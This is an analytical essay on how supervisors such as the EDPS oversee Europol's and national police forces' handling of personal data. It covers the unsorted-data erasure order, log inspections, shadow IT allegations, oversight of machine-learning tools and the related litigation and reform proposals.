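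Europol used the new rules sparingly at first. Member states sent it 653 unsorted contributions in 2023 and 597 in 2024, less than 1 percent of all their contributions, according to the European Commission. In the first three years, Europol never needed more than 18 months to deal with such data, and it used Article 18a for only one project, in 2024. This weakens its earlier claim that it had to be able to keep unsorted data for as long as an investigation lasted. Six months may still not have been enough, since the figures do not include how many datasets took longer than that. The number of contributions is also a poor measure of how many people were affected, since one contribution may be a single phone and another a server with millions of messages.

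### How much data Europol held and erased

Press reports give different sizes for Europol's data store. CORRECTIV reports that the forensic network held at least 2,000 terabytes by 2019, almost 420 times as much as Europol's official criminal databases. The Guardian's *Europol ordered to delete vast store of personal data* (2022) cites internal documents for a figure of at least 4 petabytes, or 4,000 terabytes. Both figures can be right if the store doubled in about three years, and the EDPS observed in 2020 that the amount of large datasets was growing rapidly.

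Neither figure measures how much unsorted data the order covered. Both may include several copies of the same material and data that Europol had already sorted. The EDPS removed the volume from the published version of its 2020 decision.

Reports of how many people's data was kept should also be read with care. The Guardian wrote that the store held data on at least 250,000 current or former suspects in terrorism and serious crime cases, and on many people they had been in contact with. It added that some data came from asylum seekers who had never been involved in any crime. ITPro's *Europol ordered to delete huge cache of unlawfully stored data* mentions only 250,000 individuals linked to terrorism or crime and omits the others, whom the order was meant to protect.

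It is even less clear how much Europol erased. By the deadline of 3 January 2023, the amendment had allowed it to keep part of the old stock under certain conditions. In March 2023 Wiewiórowski said that the order was still in force and that his office was assessing information Europol had submitted in mid-January, but he gave no total. The order required Europol to report figures on the old stock to the EDPS, but did not require anyone to publish them. A supervisor who wants outsiders to be able to check an erasure should require in the order that the totals be published.

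### When a periodic review is enough

The EU Court of Justice has dealt with a different situation, in which police know whose data they hold. Case C-118/22, decided in January 2024, concerned a Bulgarian man convicted of giving false testimony. After he was rehabilitated under Bulgarian law, he asked the police to remove him from their register, which included his fingerprints, photograph and DNA. The police refused because the law let them keep such data until a convicted person died.

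The court held that the Law Enforcement Directive does not allow police to store for life the biometric and genetic data of everyone convicted of an intentional offence without regularly reviewing whether the data are still needed. Convicted people must also have a right to erasure once the data are no longer needed. Storage until death can be justified only in particular circumstances, since not every convicted person poses the same risk.

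In a Czech case, C-57/23, the court accepted in November 2025 a law with no maximum storage period for such data, as long as the law sets dates for regular reviews and police check at each review whether further storage is strictly necessary.

A review can work for such records because the reviewer knows who the person is, what he did and how long ago. When the data from a phone is unsorted, the reviewer does not know who most of the people in it are and can check little more than whether the investigation is still running. The rulings are therefore a poor argument against a deadline for unsorted data, although a government that opposes deadlines may well cite them.

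### How data outlive the deadline

The need to preserve evidence gives agencies a good reason to keep data longer. Forensic staff make a series of copies, each usually smaller than the last, to isolate what analysts have asked for. They keep these copies to prove in court where evidence came from. Under its action plan, Europol would have kept unsorted datasets for this purpose even when it no longer needed them for the investigation. The analysts on the case would still have had access to them, though Europol said they would extract nothing more.

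The 2022 amendment also lets Europol keep data from a live investigation after its support for that investigation ends, if the sender asks, until the court proceedings are over. Related proceedings in another member state can extend this period. This can help defendants, whose lawyers may need the original data to show that an extract is misleading. To prevent Europol from using the stored data for new searches, a legislature could require it to seal the evidence copy and let only the court and the parties open it.

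The sender may also restart the retention period by sending the same data again. If police in Lyon sent the same phone again in August 2022, Europol could treat it as a new contribution, and the six months under the order would run until February 2023. The order does not address this. The transitional rule for older data does, because its period runs from the date Europol *first* received them, but Article 18(6a) has no such wording. Europol could keep a hash of each erased file, a short code computed from its contents, and compare it with the hashes of new files to detect resubmissions. This would find only exact duplicates, since changing one character in a file changes its hash.

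Copies held elsewhere also survive an erasure. The EDPS could make Europol tell national police about an erasure, but it has no power to make those forces delete their own copies. Within an agency, copies may remain in backups or in systems the supervisor does not know about. CORRECTIV reported such parallel systems at Europol, which denies having hidden them.

Information that analysts extract can also outlast its source. When an analyst labels someone found in the Lyon phone data as an associate, that person's details move to the main analysis system, where Europol can keep them for three years and renew the period. Sorting is meant to do this, but mistakes then become hard to correct. Suppose the analyst wrongly labels the dentist's receptionist an associate because she often texted the suspect about his appointments. Once Europol has erased the phone data, its staff can no longer see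 what the label was based on.

Europol's analysts made a similar point to the EDPS, saying they needed the original datasets to check that their intelligence was true, reliable and traceable. But to make a label checkable, Europol could keep just the few messages that support it, with their source and date, rather than everything on the phone. Its charts can show a link between two people long after the call records behind it have gone, so Europol could also keep the few records that support each link, with the same details.

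An agency can meet the deadline without actually sorting people if it gives everyone in a dataset the same label. Some member states told the European Commission that once a judge had found all the data in a case relevant, everyone who appeared in the data was connected to the crime and the sorting was complete. Europol, guided by the EDPS, has tended to treat such data as unsorted. The states' view is most plausible for a service like EncroChat, an encrypted phone network that criminals used to plan serious crimes, but even there the messages can mention relatives, victims and other people who never used the service. Dutch intelligence services similarly declared entire bulk datasets relevant. To detect this kind of blanket labelling, an inspector can pick people from a dataset at random and ask the agency which facts put each of them in their category.

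## Inspecting systems and checking logs

An inspector can check whether an agency sorted its data properly only if she knows that the data exist and where the agency keeps them. Only the agency has this information. To help inspectors get it, the law lets supervisors demand information and requires police to keep records as they work, before anyone has a reason to falsify them.

### Powers, documents and logs

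EU law guarantees national supervisors weaker powers over police than the EDPS has over Europol. Article 47 of the Law Enforcement Directive entitles them to access all the personal data that police process and all the information they need for their tasks. National law determines whether they may also arrive unannounced, question officers or test a live system.

Police must prepare several documents that an inspector can ask for. Article 24 requires a register of processing activities, with their purposes, their legal basis and any use of profiling. Before starting high-risk processing, police must write an impact assessment describing the processing, the risks to people and the measures against those risks. Article 28 requires police to consult the supervisor before processing begins if the risk remains high or the new technology itself creates a high risk. The supervisor has six weeks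 to give written advice, plus a month in complex cases. The proposed new Europol Regulation would weaken Europol's own consultation duty, according to EDRi.

Article 25 of the Law Enforcement Directive requires police systems to log when someone collects, alters, consults, discloses, combines or erases personal data. For consultation and disclosure, the log must make it possible to establish the date, time and justification and, as far as possible, who was responsible. Police must give the logs to the supervisor on request. The logs may be used only for checking that processing is lawful, self-monitoring, data security and criminal proceedings. Older systems had until May 2023 to comply, or in exceptional cases until May 2026. The directive sets no minimum period for keeping logs and does not require anyone to read them regularly.

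### From the inventory to the single search

When a supervisor inspects a police force that runs a data analysis platform, the inspectors first need an inventory, because they cannot examine systems they don't know about. The force's own register will omit any system that someone forgot or wanted to hide, so inspectors can compare it with records the force keeps for other purposes, such as software invoices, server lists and IT work plans. They can also ask a few analysts which programs they opened that morning.

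For each system, the inspectors compare the date of the impact assessment with the date officers first used the software, because an assessment written afterwards cannot have influenced the design. A technician then opens the settings and shows them which databases feed the system, when it erases data and who has administrator rights.

Inspectors also need to test the log. An inspector can watch an officer run a search, note the time and then look for the entry. She can also check whether the log contains a search mentioned in an old case file. If either entry is missing, a sample drawn from the log is weak evidence of how officers use the system. Administrators should not be able to edit the log. A force can ensure this by immediately copying each entry to a server they do not control.

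The EDPS found several faults of this kind when it inspected Europol with national experts in July 2025. It had announced the visit seven weeks in advance, and the fieldwork took two days. According to the EDPS's *Executive summary of the Europol inspection report* (2026), the log of Europol's main face recognition system kept only the last 250,000 entries by default, instead of all entries from the last three years. At 1,000 entries a day, the system would overwrite the record of a search after about eight months. Europol also had no logs showing that it had deleted face images after a case's retention period expired.

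The same system returned 50 candidates for every search, although the EDPS had recommended a minimum match score or a shorter list. The log did not record the candidates' scores or order, so an inspector could not tell if an analyst had chosen the candidate the software ranked fortieth. The EDPS had no particular concerns about the trained reviewers who checked each other's results. It also considered Europol's searches of the Schengen Information System, the EU's database of alerts on people and objects, to be well organised. But Europol lacked the staff to monitor those searches proactively. The EDPS made 29 recommendations in all.

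Once inspectors trust the log, they draw a sample of searches. They should draw it themselves, because a force that selects the sample can choose its best-documented cases. Suppose one entry shows that an officer searched for a woman's name at 2:12 a.m. on 14 March and gave the reason "burglary, case 1182". The inspector opens the case file and asks:

- Was the officer working on this case?
- Did anything in the file point to the woman before 2:12 a.m.?
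- Did the facts known at that time meet the legal threshold for the search?
- Did the search cover only databases that the law allows for this purpose?
- What did the officer do with the result?

Suppose an officer searches for a woman and records a case number as the reason. If she is his former partner and nothing in the case file leads to her, the inspector has probably found a misuse. If the officer had written only "burglary", he could have looked for a suitable case after the inspector called. A stated reason is useful if it refers to something that existed before the search and that the officer cannot change.

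### How many searches to draw

Improper searches are usually a small share of the total, so a small sample can easily miss them. Suppose a force runs 14,000 searches a year, as many as the cases in which Hesse's police used their platform, and 2 percent of the searches are improper. The chance that a randomly drawn search is proper is 0.98, and the chance that *n* such searches are all proper is 0.98ⁿ. Inspectors who want a 95 percent chance of catching at least one misuse must push this figure down to 0.05. With 148 searches it is 0.0503 and with 149 it is 0.0493, so they need 149. The general formula is:

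searches to draw = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − share of improper searches)

If only one search in a thousand is improper, the 14,000 searches contain 14 misuses. The formula gives a sample of 2,995, but it assumes that the sample is a tiny part of the whole. Here it would be about a fifth of the searches, so about 2,700 are enough. Each misuse then has about an 81 percent chance of being left out of the sample, and the chance that all 14 are left out is about 5 percent.

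| Share of improper searches | Misuses among 14,000 searches | Searches to draw | Working time at 20 minutes per search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 700 | 59 | 20 hours |
| 2% | 280 | 149 | 50 hours |
| 1% | 140 | about 300 | 100 hours |
| 0.1% | 14 | about 2,700 | 900 hours |

Ten inspectors working two eight-hour days have 160 hours, so they could handle 1 percent but not one in a thousand. They also have other things to examine. The EDPS carried out only six audits and visits in 2025 across all the EU bodies it supervises, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Most log checks therefore fall to the police's own data protection officers. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *The Law Enforcement Directive* (2026) lists these officers' role and resources among the problems found in practice.

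Even if all 149 searches are proper, there could still be well over 200 misuses a year, because the inspectors can only be reasonably confident that less than 2 percent of all searches are improper. That confidence also depends on inspectors recognising every misuse they see. If half of the improper searches have false reasons convincing enough to fool them, they need to check about 300 searches to be equally confident.

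Inspectors can find misuse more easily by looking where it is likely. Suppose software picks out 500 searches with warning signs, such as searches for colleagues, celebrities or people at the officer's own address, and these include 10 of the 14 misuses. Inspectors who check about 130 of the 500 at random have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one misuse. This method finds only the kinds of misuse that someone anticipated, so inspectors should also draw a random sample from all searches.

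Neither sample can show that the platform itself is lawful, because every search could match its stated reason even if the platform should never have held the victims' records being searched.

### Dropping the reason from the log

The UK kept the logging duty in its own law after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 removed the requirement that police record a justification when they consult or disclose data. They must still log the date and time and, as far as possible, the person responsible.

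The government argued that someone who misuses police data is unlikely to type in the true reason, so the recorded reason rarely helps an investigation. Officers also had to enter it by hand, and the government estimated that its data reforms would save 1.5 million hours of police time a year.

Dishonest officers will lie about their reasons, but a lie in the log is useful evidence because an inspector can test it and the officer cannot revise it. If the officer had not written "case 1182", the inspector would have to ask him months later why he searched for the woman, and even an honest officer may no longer remember. The government's point about wasted time is stronger, though it applies mainly to typing. Software could copy the case number from the file the officer has open and prompt him for a reason only if no file is open.

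### Europol's parallel systems

At Europol, logging was weak in the forensic environment that later led to the EDPS's 2022 erasure order. In 2026, Computer Weekly, Solomon and CORRECTIV published a joint investigation of this environment, which included the Computer Forensic Network. The investigation was based on leaked emails, internal reports and interviews with anonymous former officials.

In February 2019 Europol's data protection officer, Daniel Drewer, warned the agency's deputy directors that 99 percent of its data was in this network, without basic safeguards. Many users appeared to have administrator rights, which can let a person alter data and then delete the log entry showing the change. Drewer feared that the EDPS might ban the processing, which could nearly shut down Europol's operational work. An internal security assessment that year found 32 problems, nine of high severity.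 They included missing logs of administrators' actions and poor protection of existing logs.

Europol answered that a policy with rules on user access and audit logging had covered the network since 2012. That may be true, but a policy does not show that the system produced the logs. The EDPS's findings support the journalists on this point. In late 2023 inspectors still could not always tell whether someone had accessed or modified particular personal data, and could only infer it.

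In February 2026 the EDPS told parliamentarians that it would stop monitoring the network, although Europol had not carried out 15 of 150 recommendations. The EDPS acknowledged that some of the 15 concerned "issues of particular importance". It had used a similar argument in 2025 to close its follow-up of inspections from 2017 to 2019, citing Europol's high implementation rate and leaving the remaining actions to the agency. However, a 90 percent implementation rate is not very reassuring if the outstanding recommendations include core security measures.

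The investigation's more serious allegation is that Europol hid a tool called the "Pressure Cooker" from the EDPS. Europol says this was only an internal name for its Internet Facing Operational Environment, which collects and filters material from public sources, and that it reported its systems openly. It calls the allegation "a misrepresentation of the facts".

A leaked internal email contradicts part of this account. In it, an IT official told the head of Europol's online counter-terrorism unit that the system the unit called by the official name was really an environment "prepared in emergency mode" and run entirely by the unit. In October 2022 another employee warned senior officials that regulators might soon learn of the "irregular situation". These emails are good evidence that an unofficial system existed alongside the planned one, but they do not show how much data it processed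 or whether Europol's leadership decided to conceal it.

The published accounts also differ on when the EDPS found out. Computer Weekly reports that the concealment ended in 2019, but the EDPS told the journalists that nobody mentioned the tool in the inquiry it opened that year. The EDPS first saw the name in Europol's IT work plan for 2022, as shorthand for a proposed interim system. A former official described the EDPS's inspections to CORRECTIV and its partners as "a polite conversation". He said that when the EDPS examined the handling of a Dutch activist's data in 2022, it checked the formal databases but not the Pressure Cooker, where the data had been processed.

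Former officials say that staff installed extra computers and storage outside the normal procedures. If so, an inspection that started from the agency's own list would have missed this equipment, but purchase records and a physical count of the servers might have revealed it.

In October 2025 Europol consulted the EDPS on a tool called the Quick Response Area, which one former official considers an attempt to legalise the Pressure Cooker. The EDPS warned that the tool could become another full parallel environment. After the investigation appeared, 19 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to make any expansion of Europol conditional on compliance. According to Computer Weekly's *MEPs urge European Commission to take action over Europol’s shadow IT*, the EDPS also said the evidence may point to more uncontrolled processing than Europol had acknowledged.

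In July 2026 the campaign group Front-LEX asked the EDPS to ban all Europol processing that breaks EU law, according to Computer Weekly's *Complaint urges ban on ‘unlawful’ Europol processing of personal data* (2026). The complaint was still pending in September, according to Statewatch's *New Europol proposal pushes for deregulation and more AI in policing* (2026). The EDPS has begun a fact-finding investigation into both systems. Oren's *Europol Faces Renewed Scrutiny Over Data Protection Failures* (2026) reports that the EDPS has not established any new violation so far and will use the results to decide whether to take further action.

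### BriefCam in France

The French data protection authority, the CNIL, also learned of a questionable system from journalists. In November 2023 the investigative outlet Disclose reported that the national police had been using BriefCam since 2015. The program searches recorded video for people and vehicles by features such as clothing or colour, and can recognise faces.

The CNIL, France's data protection authority, inspected the interior ministry's use of video analysis software and published its conclusions in December 2024. It accepted that police may use the software on existing recordings in criminal investigations. But the ministry had not completed the required formalities, including a declaration to the CNIL that its use complied with the rules. The CNIL gave the ministry formal notice to complete them and to restrict the face recognition function.

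By then, police had had the program for about nine years. An inspector who read "video analysis" in a register would not have known that the program included face recognition. Inspectors have to ask what officers use a program for and what the purchased version can do, and test whether an ordinary user can switch those functions on.

### Supervising Europol's machine learning

Prior consultation is meant to catch such problems before anyone uses the software. Its first major test at Europol concerned models for sorting decrypted messages from a cross-border investigation. Computer Weekly's *Hungry for data* identifies the source as EncroChat, whose users had exchanged more than 60 million messages. Europol wanted to run seven models over the whole dataset once, so that its analysts would have fewer messages to read. Europol first argued that this was not a new type of processing with specific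 risks, but the EDPS insisted on a consultation.

The EDPS concluded in March 2021 that it could not judge whether the processing was lawful because Europol had supplied too little information. The formal notification did not describe the processing, according to the EDPS's *Opinion on a prior consultation requested by Europol* (2022). For a model that compares faces, Europol cited 99.8 percent accuracy on a standard set of test photographs, but did not explain whether this held for people of different ages and ethnic origins.

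The EDPS also asked Europol to mark all data that came from a model. Suppose a model wrongly attributes a message about a drug delivery to a man, and an analyst copies his name into another database. If Europol later discovers the error, the mark lets its staff find and correct the copy. At the time, Europol could not fully audit who had accessed which data, so the EDPS urged it to add this capability quickly.

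During the consultation, Europol had assured the EDPS that strict safeguards against bias governed the training of the models. In September 2021 ten inspectors went to The Hague and found problems that the EDPS could not have discovered from Europol's letters. Europol's staff had written almost no documentation on monitoring the training while they were developing the models. All the development documents the EDPS had received dated from after the work stopped, and nobody had considered the risks of bias or statistical error.

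Europol never used these models in operations. The 2022 amendment then gave it a legal basis for research projects, including the "training, testing and validation of algorithms" (Eurlexa, 2022, a copy of the regulation).

Europol introduced its first in-house AI system, EU Cares, in October 2023. It downloads reports of suspected child abuse images from a US clearing house, compares them with Europol's data and forwards them to national police. The EDPS found that Europol had not fully assessed the risks of automating these steps, since a wrong match could mark an innocent person as a distributor of such images. Europol agreed to label doubtful data "unconfirmed" and to improve how it removes withdrawn reports. By January 2025 the system had sent out 780,000 reports. Nobody has published how many were wrong, but Germany's federal police agency, which receives reports directly from the same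 clearing house, found that 48 percent of those it received in 2024 were not relevant under criminal law. That figure reflects the quality of the incoming reports, not errors by EU Cares, but it shows how much unsuitable material such a system may pass on.

The EDPS's workload is growing. In 2025 it issued eight opinions on new or changed Europol systems, including models that would help sort uncategorised data. Europol paused a consultation on software that blurs children's faces because it was unclear which rules applied to training the software on public images. An internal Europol plan from 2023 lists 25 possible AI models.

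Consultation has therefore made Europol stop and reconsider some projects, but it cannot ensure that the agency follows the advice. The face recognition system that still displayed 50 candidates in 2025 had also been through a consultation, and only a visit revealed that Europol had not acted on the recommendation.

Other reviewers have learned less. Europol has had a fundamental rights officer since 2023, but he has admitted in several of his non-binding reports that no tools exist for assessing how AI affects fundamental rights. The parliamentarians who scrutinise Europol asked for a detailed report on its AI programme and received four pages of general description.

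### Asking the supervisor to look

A person can also prompt an inspection. If police refuse to tell her what data they hold about her, Article 17 of the Law Enforcement Directive lets her ask the supervisor to check on her behalf. The supervisor may then tell her only that it has made all the necessary checks.

Case C-333/22, which the EU Court of Justice decided in November 2023, concerned a Belgian man who received such an answer. The authorities had refused him a security clearance for a job because records showed he had taken part in ten demonstrations. He asked Belgium's police data supervisor for access to his records, and it replied only that it had carried out the necessary checks.

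The court held that closing a check in this way is a legally binding decision, so the person must be able to challenge it in court. The supervisor may tell her more than the minimum if doing so does not endanger the purpose of the secrecy. If it tells her nothing more, a judge must still be able to examine the supervisor's reasons and the evidence behind them. A supervisor therefore has to keep a record of what it checked.

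These requests also lead the supervisor to records that neither the police nor its own sampling selected. But they come only from people who suspect that police hold data on them. At EU level, suing Europol is rarely a good alternative. Of 11 cases individuals have brought against the agency since 2023, the court considered only one admissible, according to Statewatch's *Europol silences critics with expensive private law firm*.

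### Whether a minister can answer for the software

Parliament can also ask the responsible minister how a system works, but the minister may not know. Nicklas (2026), in *Unwissen schützt vor Verantwortung nicht*, treats this as a constitutional problem separate from privacy. The German constitution requires the government to answer to parliament. Nicklas argues that the government can do this only if it understands how the products it uses work, and that political responsibility otherwise exists only in form.

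Nicklas's argument is most convincing if it applies to the ministry as a whole. Few ministers understand DNA analysis, but they can answer for the police laboratories that perform it because the laboratories employ people who understand the method and have to explain it to the minister. Similarly, somebody in the ministry must be able to find out how the software reaches its results and how often it is wrong, without relying entirely on the supplier.

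If even the Fraunhofer Institute could not estimate the false alarm rate of Bavaria's Palantir platform, Bavaria does not meet this standard. Even an honest interior minister could not give a useful answer to a member of the state parliament who asked for that rate.

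## Making a supervisor's decision hold

When a supervisor orders an agency to change its practice, the agency can comply, challenge the order in court or hope for a new law. Europol never challenged the EDPS's January 2022 order to sort or erase its unsorted data, but the order lost much of its force within six months because the EU legislature changed the rules it was based on.

### From advice to fines

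The EDPS can take increasingly drastic measures against Europol:

| Measure | What Europol must do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Advice, for example after a prior consultation | Take it into account | Europol can go ahead without following it |
| Warning or admonishment | Nothing specific | Europol chooses the remedy and the pace |
| Order to comply, or to correct or erase data | Carry out the order, by a deadline if the EDPS sets one | The EDPS relies largely on Europol's own reports to learn whether it complied |
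| Temporary or permanent ban | Stop the processing | A ban can disrupt live investigations, so the EDPS hesitates to use it |
| Fine | Pay, if it has defied an order | The sums are small for a public agency |

In the unsorted data case, the EDPS took about 32 months from opening its inquiry to issuing its order, partly because it first let Europol propose its own solution. When the order came, a reform of the Europol Regulation was well advanced.

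Fines put little financial pressure on an agency. Regulation 2018/1725 caps them at €50,000 per infringement and €500,000 a year. The money goes into the EU budget, which also funds Europol. A fine therefore works mainly through publicity and the questions parliamentarians then ask.

The Law Enforcement Directive requires states to give supervisors effective powers to correct breaches by national police. It gives warnings, erasure orders and bans as examples but does not require fines. This is one reason similar breaches have different consequences, such as a fine for the Swedish police over Clearview and a reprimand for the Finnish police.

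### Who can go to court

Europol can ask the General Court, the lower of the two EU courts in Luxembourg, to annul an EDPS decision. It has two months to do so, plus ten days for distance, after which the decision becomes final. If Europol sues, the decision stays in force unless the court suspends it. The losing side can appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. National police can challenge their supervisor's orders in national courts.

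In such a case the supervisor is the defendant and can argue for its order before a judge. It is in a much weaker position if a new law threatens the order, because Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union limits who may challenge EU legislation:

- Member states, the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission may challenge any EU law without showing that it affects them.
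- The Court of Auditors, the European Central Bank and the Committee of the Regions may sue to protect their own powers.
- Anyone else who wants to challenge a legislative act must show that it concerns them directly and individually.

To challenge an EU act not addressed to it, the EDPS must show direct concern, just as companies and private individuals must. This means the act must directly affect the applicant's legal situation and leave no discretion to those who carry it out.

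### How the legislature answered the order

The Commission had proposed a reform of the Europol Regulation in December 2020, and the EDPS had welcomed it with some reservations. That proposal did not contain the two articles that later displaced the order. *Opinion of Advocate General Campos Sánchez-Bordona delivered on 8 May 2025* describes their history. An advocate general is a member of the Court of Justice who gives an independent opinion before the judges decide.

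Europol received the order on 3 January 2022. By 19 January, national delegations in the Council were discussing a new article on the data Europol already held, and many welcomed it. A Council document of 24 January noted that the order "could have operational consequences for Europol's action" and called for rapid adoption of the reform. It said the new article would clarify the situation of existing data, "in particular in the context of" the order. Parliament and Council negotiators added the articles on 1 February, after their last round of talks.

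Europol still had about six weeks to challenge the order. It had little reason to, since the legislature was about to give it most of what it could have won in court.

Parliament voted on the amended text of the European Commission's proposal at its session of 2 to 5 May, and the regulation took effect on 28 June. It contained two transitional articles:

- Article 74a let member states and certain EU bodies approve, after the fact, Europol's use of unsorted data they had already sent, if it served an ongoing investigation.
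- Article 74b gave Europol more time to sort the rest of its old data.

If French police had sent Europol the Lyon suspect's phone in 2020, the order would have required Europol to delete the dentist's messages by 3 January 2023. Article 74a would have let Europol keep them for as long as it supported the investigation, if France asked in time. In *General Court*, Wahl describes the articles as letting member states authorise the processing retroactively.

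The EDPS had no formal chance to comment on the two articles in advance. The Commission must consult it on legislative proposals that affect data protection, but this duty does not cover what ministers and parliamentarians add during negotiations.

In July 2022 the EDPS asked Europol whether it was still carrying out the order. Europol replied on 22 August that it was implementing certain points but could not say what would happen at the January deadline or whether it would send further reports. It added that it had already deleted certain contributions and so had not applied the new articles to them.

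### The EDPS goes to court

In September 2022 the EDPS asked the General Court to annul both articles (Case T-578/22). According to Agence Europe, it argued that they retroactively legalised what it had found unlawful and threatened its independence. Article 8(3) of the EU Charter requires an independent authority to supervise the use of personal data.

The General Court held the action inadmissible on 6 September 2023, so it never decided whether the articles were lawful. The CJEU's press release on the case, *The action brought by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS)* (2023), gives as the central reason that the articles "do not directly affect his legal situation". They changed the rules that the EDPS applies but left its powers intact. They also gave Europol some discretion over whether to keep processing particular data, so their effect was not automatic. The General Court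 added that the order was an administrative decision and could not affect legislation.

The EDPS also relied on a 1990 judgment in which the Court of Justice allowed the European Parliament to sue over laws that infringed its powers. The treaty gave Parliament no such right at the time, and the Court filled the gap to preserve the balance between the institutions. The General Court refused to do the same for the EDPS because it is not one of the institutions and, unlike Parliament then, can already sue if it meets the ordinary conditions.

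On appeal, Campos Sánchez-Bordona agreed that the EDPS has no special right to sue but thought it met the ordinary conditions in this case. In his view, the articles were a "tailored" response to one final decision, so they concerned the EDPS directly and individually. He also criticised the General Court for ruling on the merits of the claim that the articles harmed the EDPS's independence, when it only had to ask whether the claim was plausible. He proposed sending the case back for a full hearing.

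The Court of Justice did not follow him. Its judgment in Case C-698/23 P is dated 17 November 2026 (CDE Universitat de València, 2026). According to Baldari's *La Corte di giustizia contro il Garante europeo dei dati* (2026), the judges noted that the EDPS is not a constitutional body and therefore has a limited mandate. The judgment leaves open whether the articles are lawful and, as Alexandersson notes, whether Europol's continued use of the data is compatible with fundamental rights.

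The Council, Parliament and Commission had a serious argument for this result. If a supervisor could challenge any law that changed the rules it applies, it could delay much of the EU's data protection legislation, and other agencies might claim the same right. But the advocate general's narrower approach would have avoided this, because few laws respond to a single final order. The EDPS told the judges that it would have accepted the new rules if they had applied only to the future.

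The EDPS might well have lost even after a full hearing. The advocate general considered that a legislature does not generally infringe an authority's independence by changing the substance of the rules the authority applies. He also thought it debatable whether the articles were retroactive.

Companies that challenge supervisors' decisions have better prospects than supervisors that challenge laws. In February 2026 the CJEU (2026) allowed WhatsApp to contest a binding decision of the European Data Protection Board, even though it was addressed to national authorities, because it changed WhatsApp's legal position and left those authorities no discretion over the result. The court applied the same test as in the Europol case, but supervisors will rarely pass it when they challenge a law, since a law can deprive a decision of effect without taking away any of the supervisor's powers.

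A commentary from Utrecht University on the General Court's ruling in *Case T-578/22* concludes that the EDPS must make "the best of it" with its limited administrative powers. The EDPS also worried about "anticipatory obedience", where a supervisor weakens an order because it expects the legislature to overturn a strict one. There is no public evidence that the EDPS has done this, but it would be hard to detect from outside.

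### Other ways to challenge the law

Member states' two-month period to challenge Articles 74a and 74b expired in 2022, but a national court can still ask the Court of Justice whether the articles are valid. For example, a defendant might raise the question at trial if the evidence against him came from a match in data that Europol kept under Article 74a.

This route depends on someone learning that Europol kept the data. A defendant's lawyers may find out, but the dentist in the Lyon example almost certainly will not, even though she has the stronger complaint. The EDPS has no right to join such a case, though the Court of Justice can ask it for information.

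### How an order could last longer

The legislature could easily displace the order because the EDPS had derived its time limit by analogy from another provision of the Europol Regulation, and an ordinary amendment could replace it. If a court had held that the Charter forbids an agency to keep bystanders' data for that long, a new regulation could not have overridden the judgment. The German Länder faced this constraint after 2023, when they could rewrite their police laws but could not overrule the Federal Constitutional Court.

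Europol's decision not to sue therefore put the EDPS at a disadvantage that was easy to miss, because no judge ever confirmed the EDPS's reasoning. A supervisor cannot force an agency to sue, but it can base an order on the Charter as well as on the agency's own regulation and explain separately why each requires the order. If the legislature then amended the regulation, it would at least have to explain why the amendment complies with the Charter.

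Staged deadlines would help too. The order gave Europol a single twelve-month deadline for the old stock. If it had instead required Europol to sort or erase one twelfth of the stock each month, starting with the oldest data, five deadlines covering about 42 percent of the stock would have passed before the amendment took effect on 28 June 2022. Europol confirmed in a letter of August 2022 that the new articles made no difference to contributions it had already deleted.

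A good argument against this approach is that erasure cannot be undone, so the evidence is gone even if a court later annuls the order. A supervisor that hurried to erase data before parliament could vote would also seem to be evading democratic control. The monthly stages are easiest to defend if the supervisor sets them for practical reasons, such as making progress measurable, and if the agency can request an exception for a dataset needed in a live case.

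### What the Commission proposed in June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the European Commission proposed a new Europol Regulation, COM(2026) 580. The Commission's two main reasons are that information about crime is scattered among authorities and systems that do not connect it in time, and that police still organise most of their work nationally although criminal networks operate across borders.

The Commission praises the 2022 reform for allowing Europol to process large and complex datasets, but argues that needs have grown faster than expected. It considers large-scale processing no longer an exception but a core part of police cooperation. In its December 2025 evaluation, the Commission found that Europol's mandate no longer fully matches the scale and complexity of the threats, and listed the limits on processing information among the obstacles.

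The Commission's figures on unsorted data only partly support this. Europol received few unsorted contributions and used the exception for ongoing investigations only once, which suggests that the present limits have rarely restricted its work. The rules may have discouraged states from sending such data, but the Commission would need figures on what states withheld to show this.

Four of the proposed changes matter most to an overseer.

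The main exception to the sorting rule, which allows analysis before sorting, now requires a specific ongoing investigation. The new text would loosen that requirement and, Eunews reported, set no specific end date. Statewatch warns of "unprecedented access" to data on current and *potential* cross-border investigations. A supervisor can check whether an investigation exists by asking for its file number and opening date, but almost any data might be relevant to one that nobody has opened yet.

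**A shared environment for data and analysis.** Alongside the shared data space for common cases, the Commission wants nationally managed information to be "systematically made available" to Europol. At present an officer usually decides whether to send information, so someone has a chance to ask whether the transfer is lawful. If transfers become automatic, the filters that decide what leaves a national system need the same scrutiny as a search program.

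The data space also makes it less clear whom a supervisor should address. Suppose the EDPS orders Europol to erase a witness's record from the space while a Spanish investigator is using it in a case. The legislature has to settle whether the order also removes the record for the Spanish police, or whether the Spanish supervisor must issue a second order. EU-LISA, the agency that runs the EU's large police and border databases, would help develop and manage Europol's information services, so a third body might hold copies or logs.

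Europol can already begin urgent high-risk processing before the EDPS has given its advice, and EDRi expects the proposal to weaken the duty to consult. An exception for emergencies is reasonable, since a supervisor should not delay the search for an abducted child by six weeks. But overseers can tell whether emergencies remain rare only if Europol records the facts that made each case urgent and reports the number of cases every year.

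When Europol invokes urgency to start processing without waiting for the EDPS, its internal data protection officer helps to assess whether the case is urgent and oversees the processing. The more often Europol does this, the more depends on this one official. Daniel Drewer, the officer at Europol, identified the problems in the forensic network in 2019, well before outside inspectors understood them, but a warning from him could not stop the processing. An internal officer can refer an unresolved problem to the management board and then to the EDPS, which makes the officer a useful early source of information for the supervisor but not a replacement for it.

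Bellaert (2026), in *With greater power comes no extra accountability*, concludes that the proposal expands Europol's powers without repairing the gaps in its accountability. The changes he lists are closer cooperation with private companies, a larger role in exchanging police data, new duties on states to supply data and a stronger presence in the member states. He also thinks a "European FBI" is still far off, since the proposal mostly extends and codifies what Europol already does.

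### What the linked proposal gives and takes away

The second proposal, the European Commission's COM(2026) 314, would write the EDPS's powers over all EU police and judicial agencies into Regulation 2018/1725, including the power to fine them over operational data. This would strengthen oversight of Frontex but change little at Europol, where the EDPS already has such powers. The proposal would also add safeguards on logs and require agencies to keep records of their processing activities.

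Other changes would make supervision harder:

- Agencies would have 96 hours instead of 72 to report a data breach to the EDPS, and would have to report only breaches likely to cause a high risk to people. The agency would make that judgement itself, so the EDPS might never hear of a breach that the agency had underestimated.
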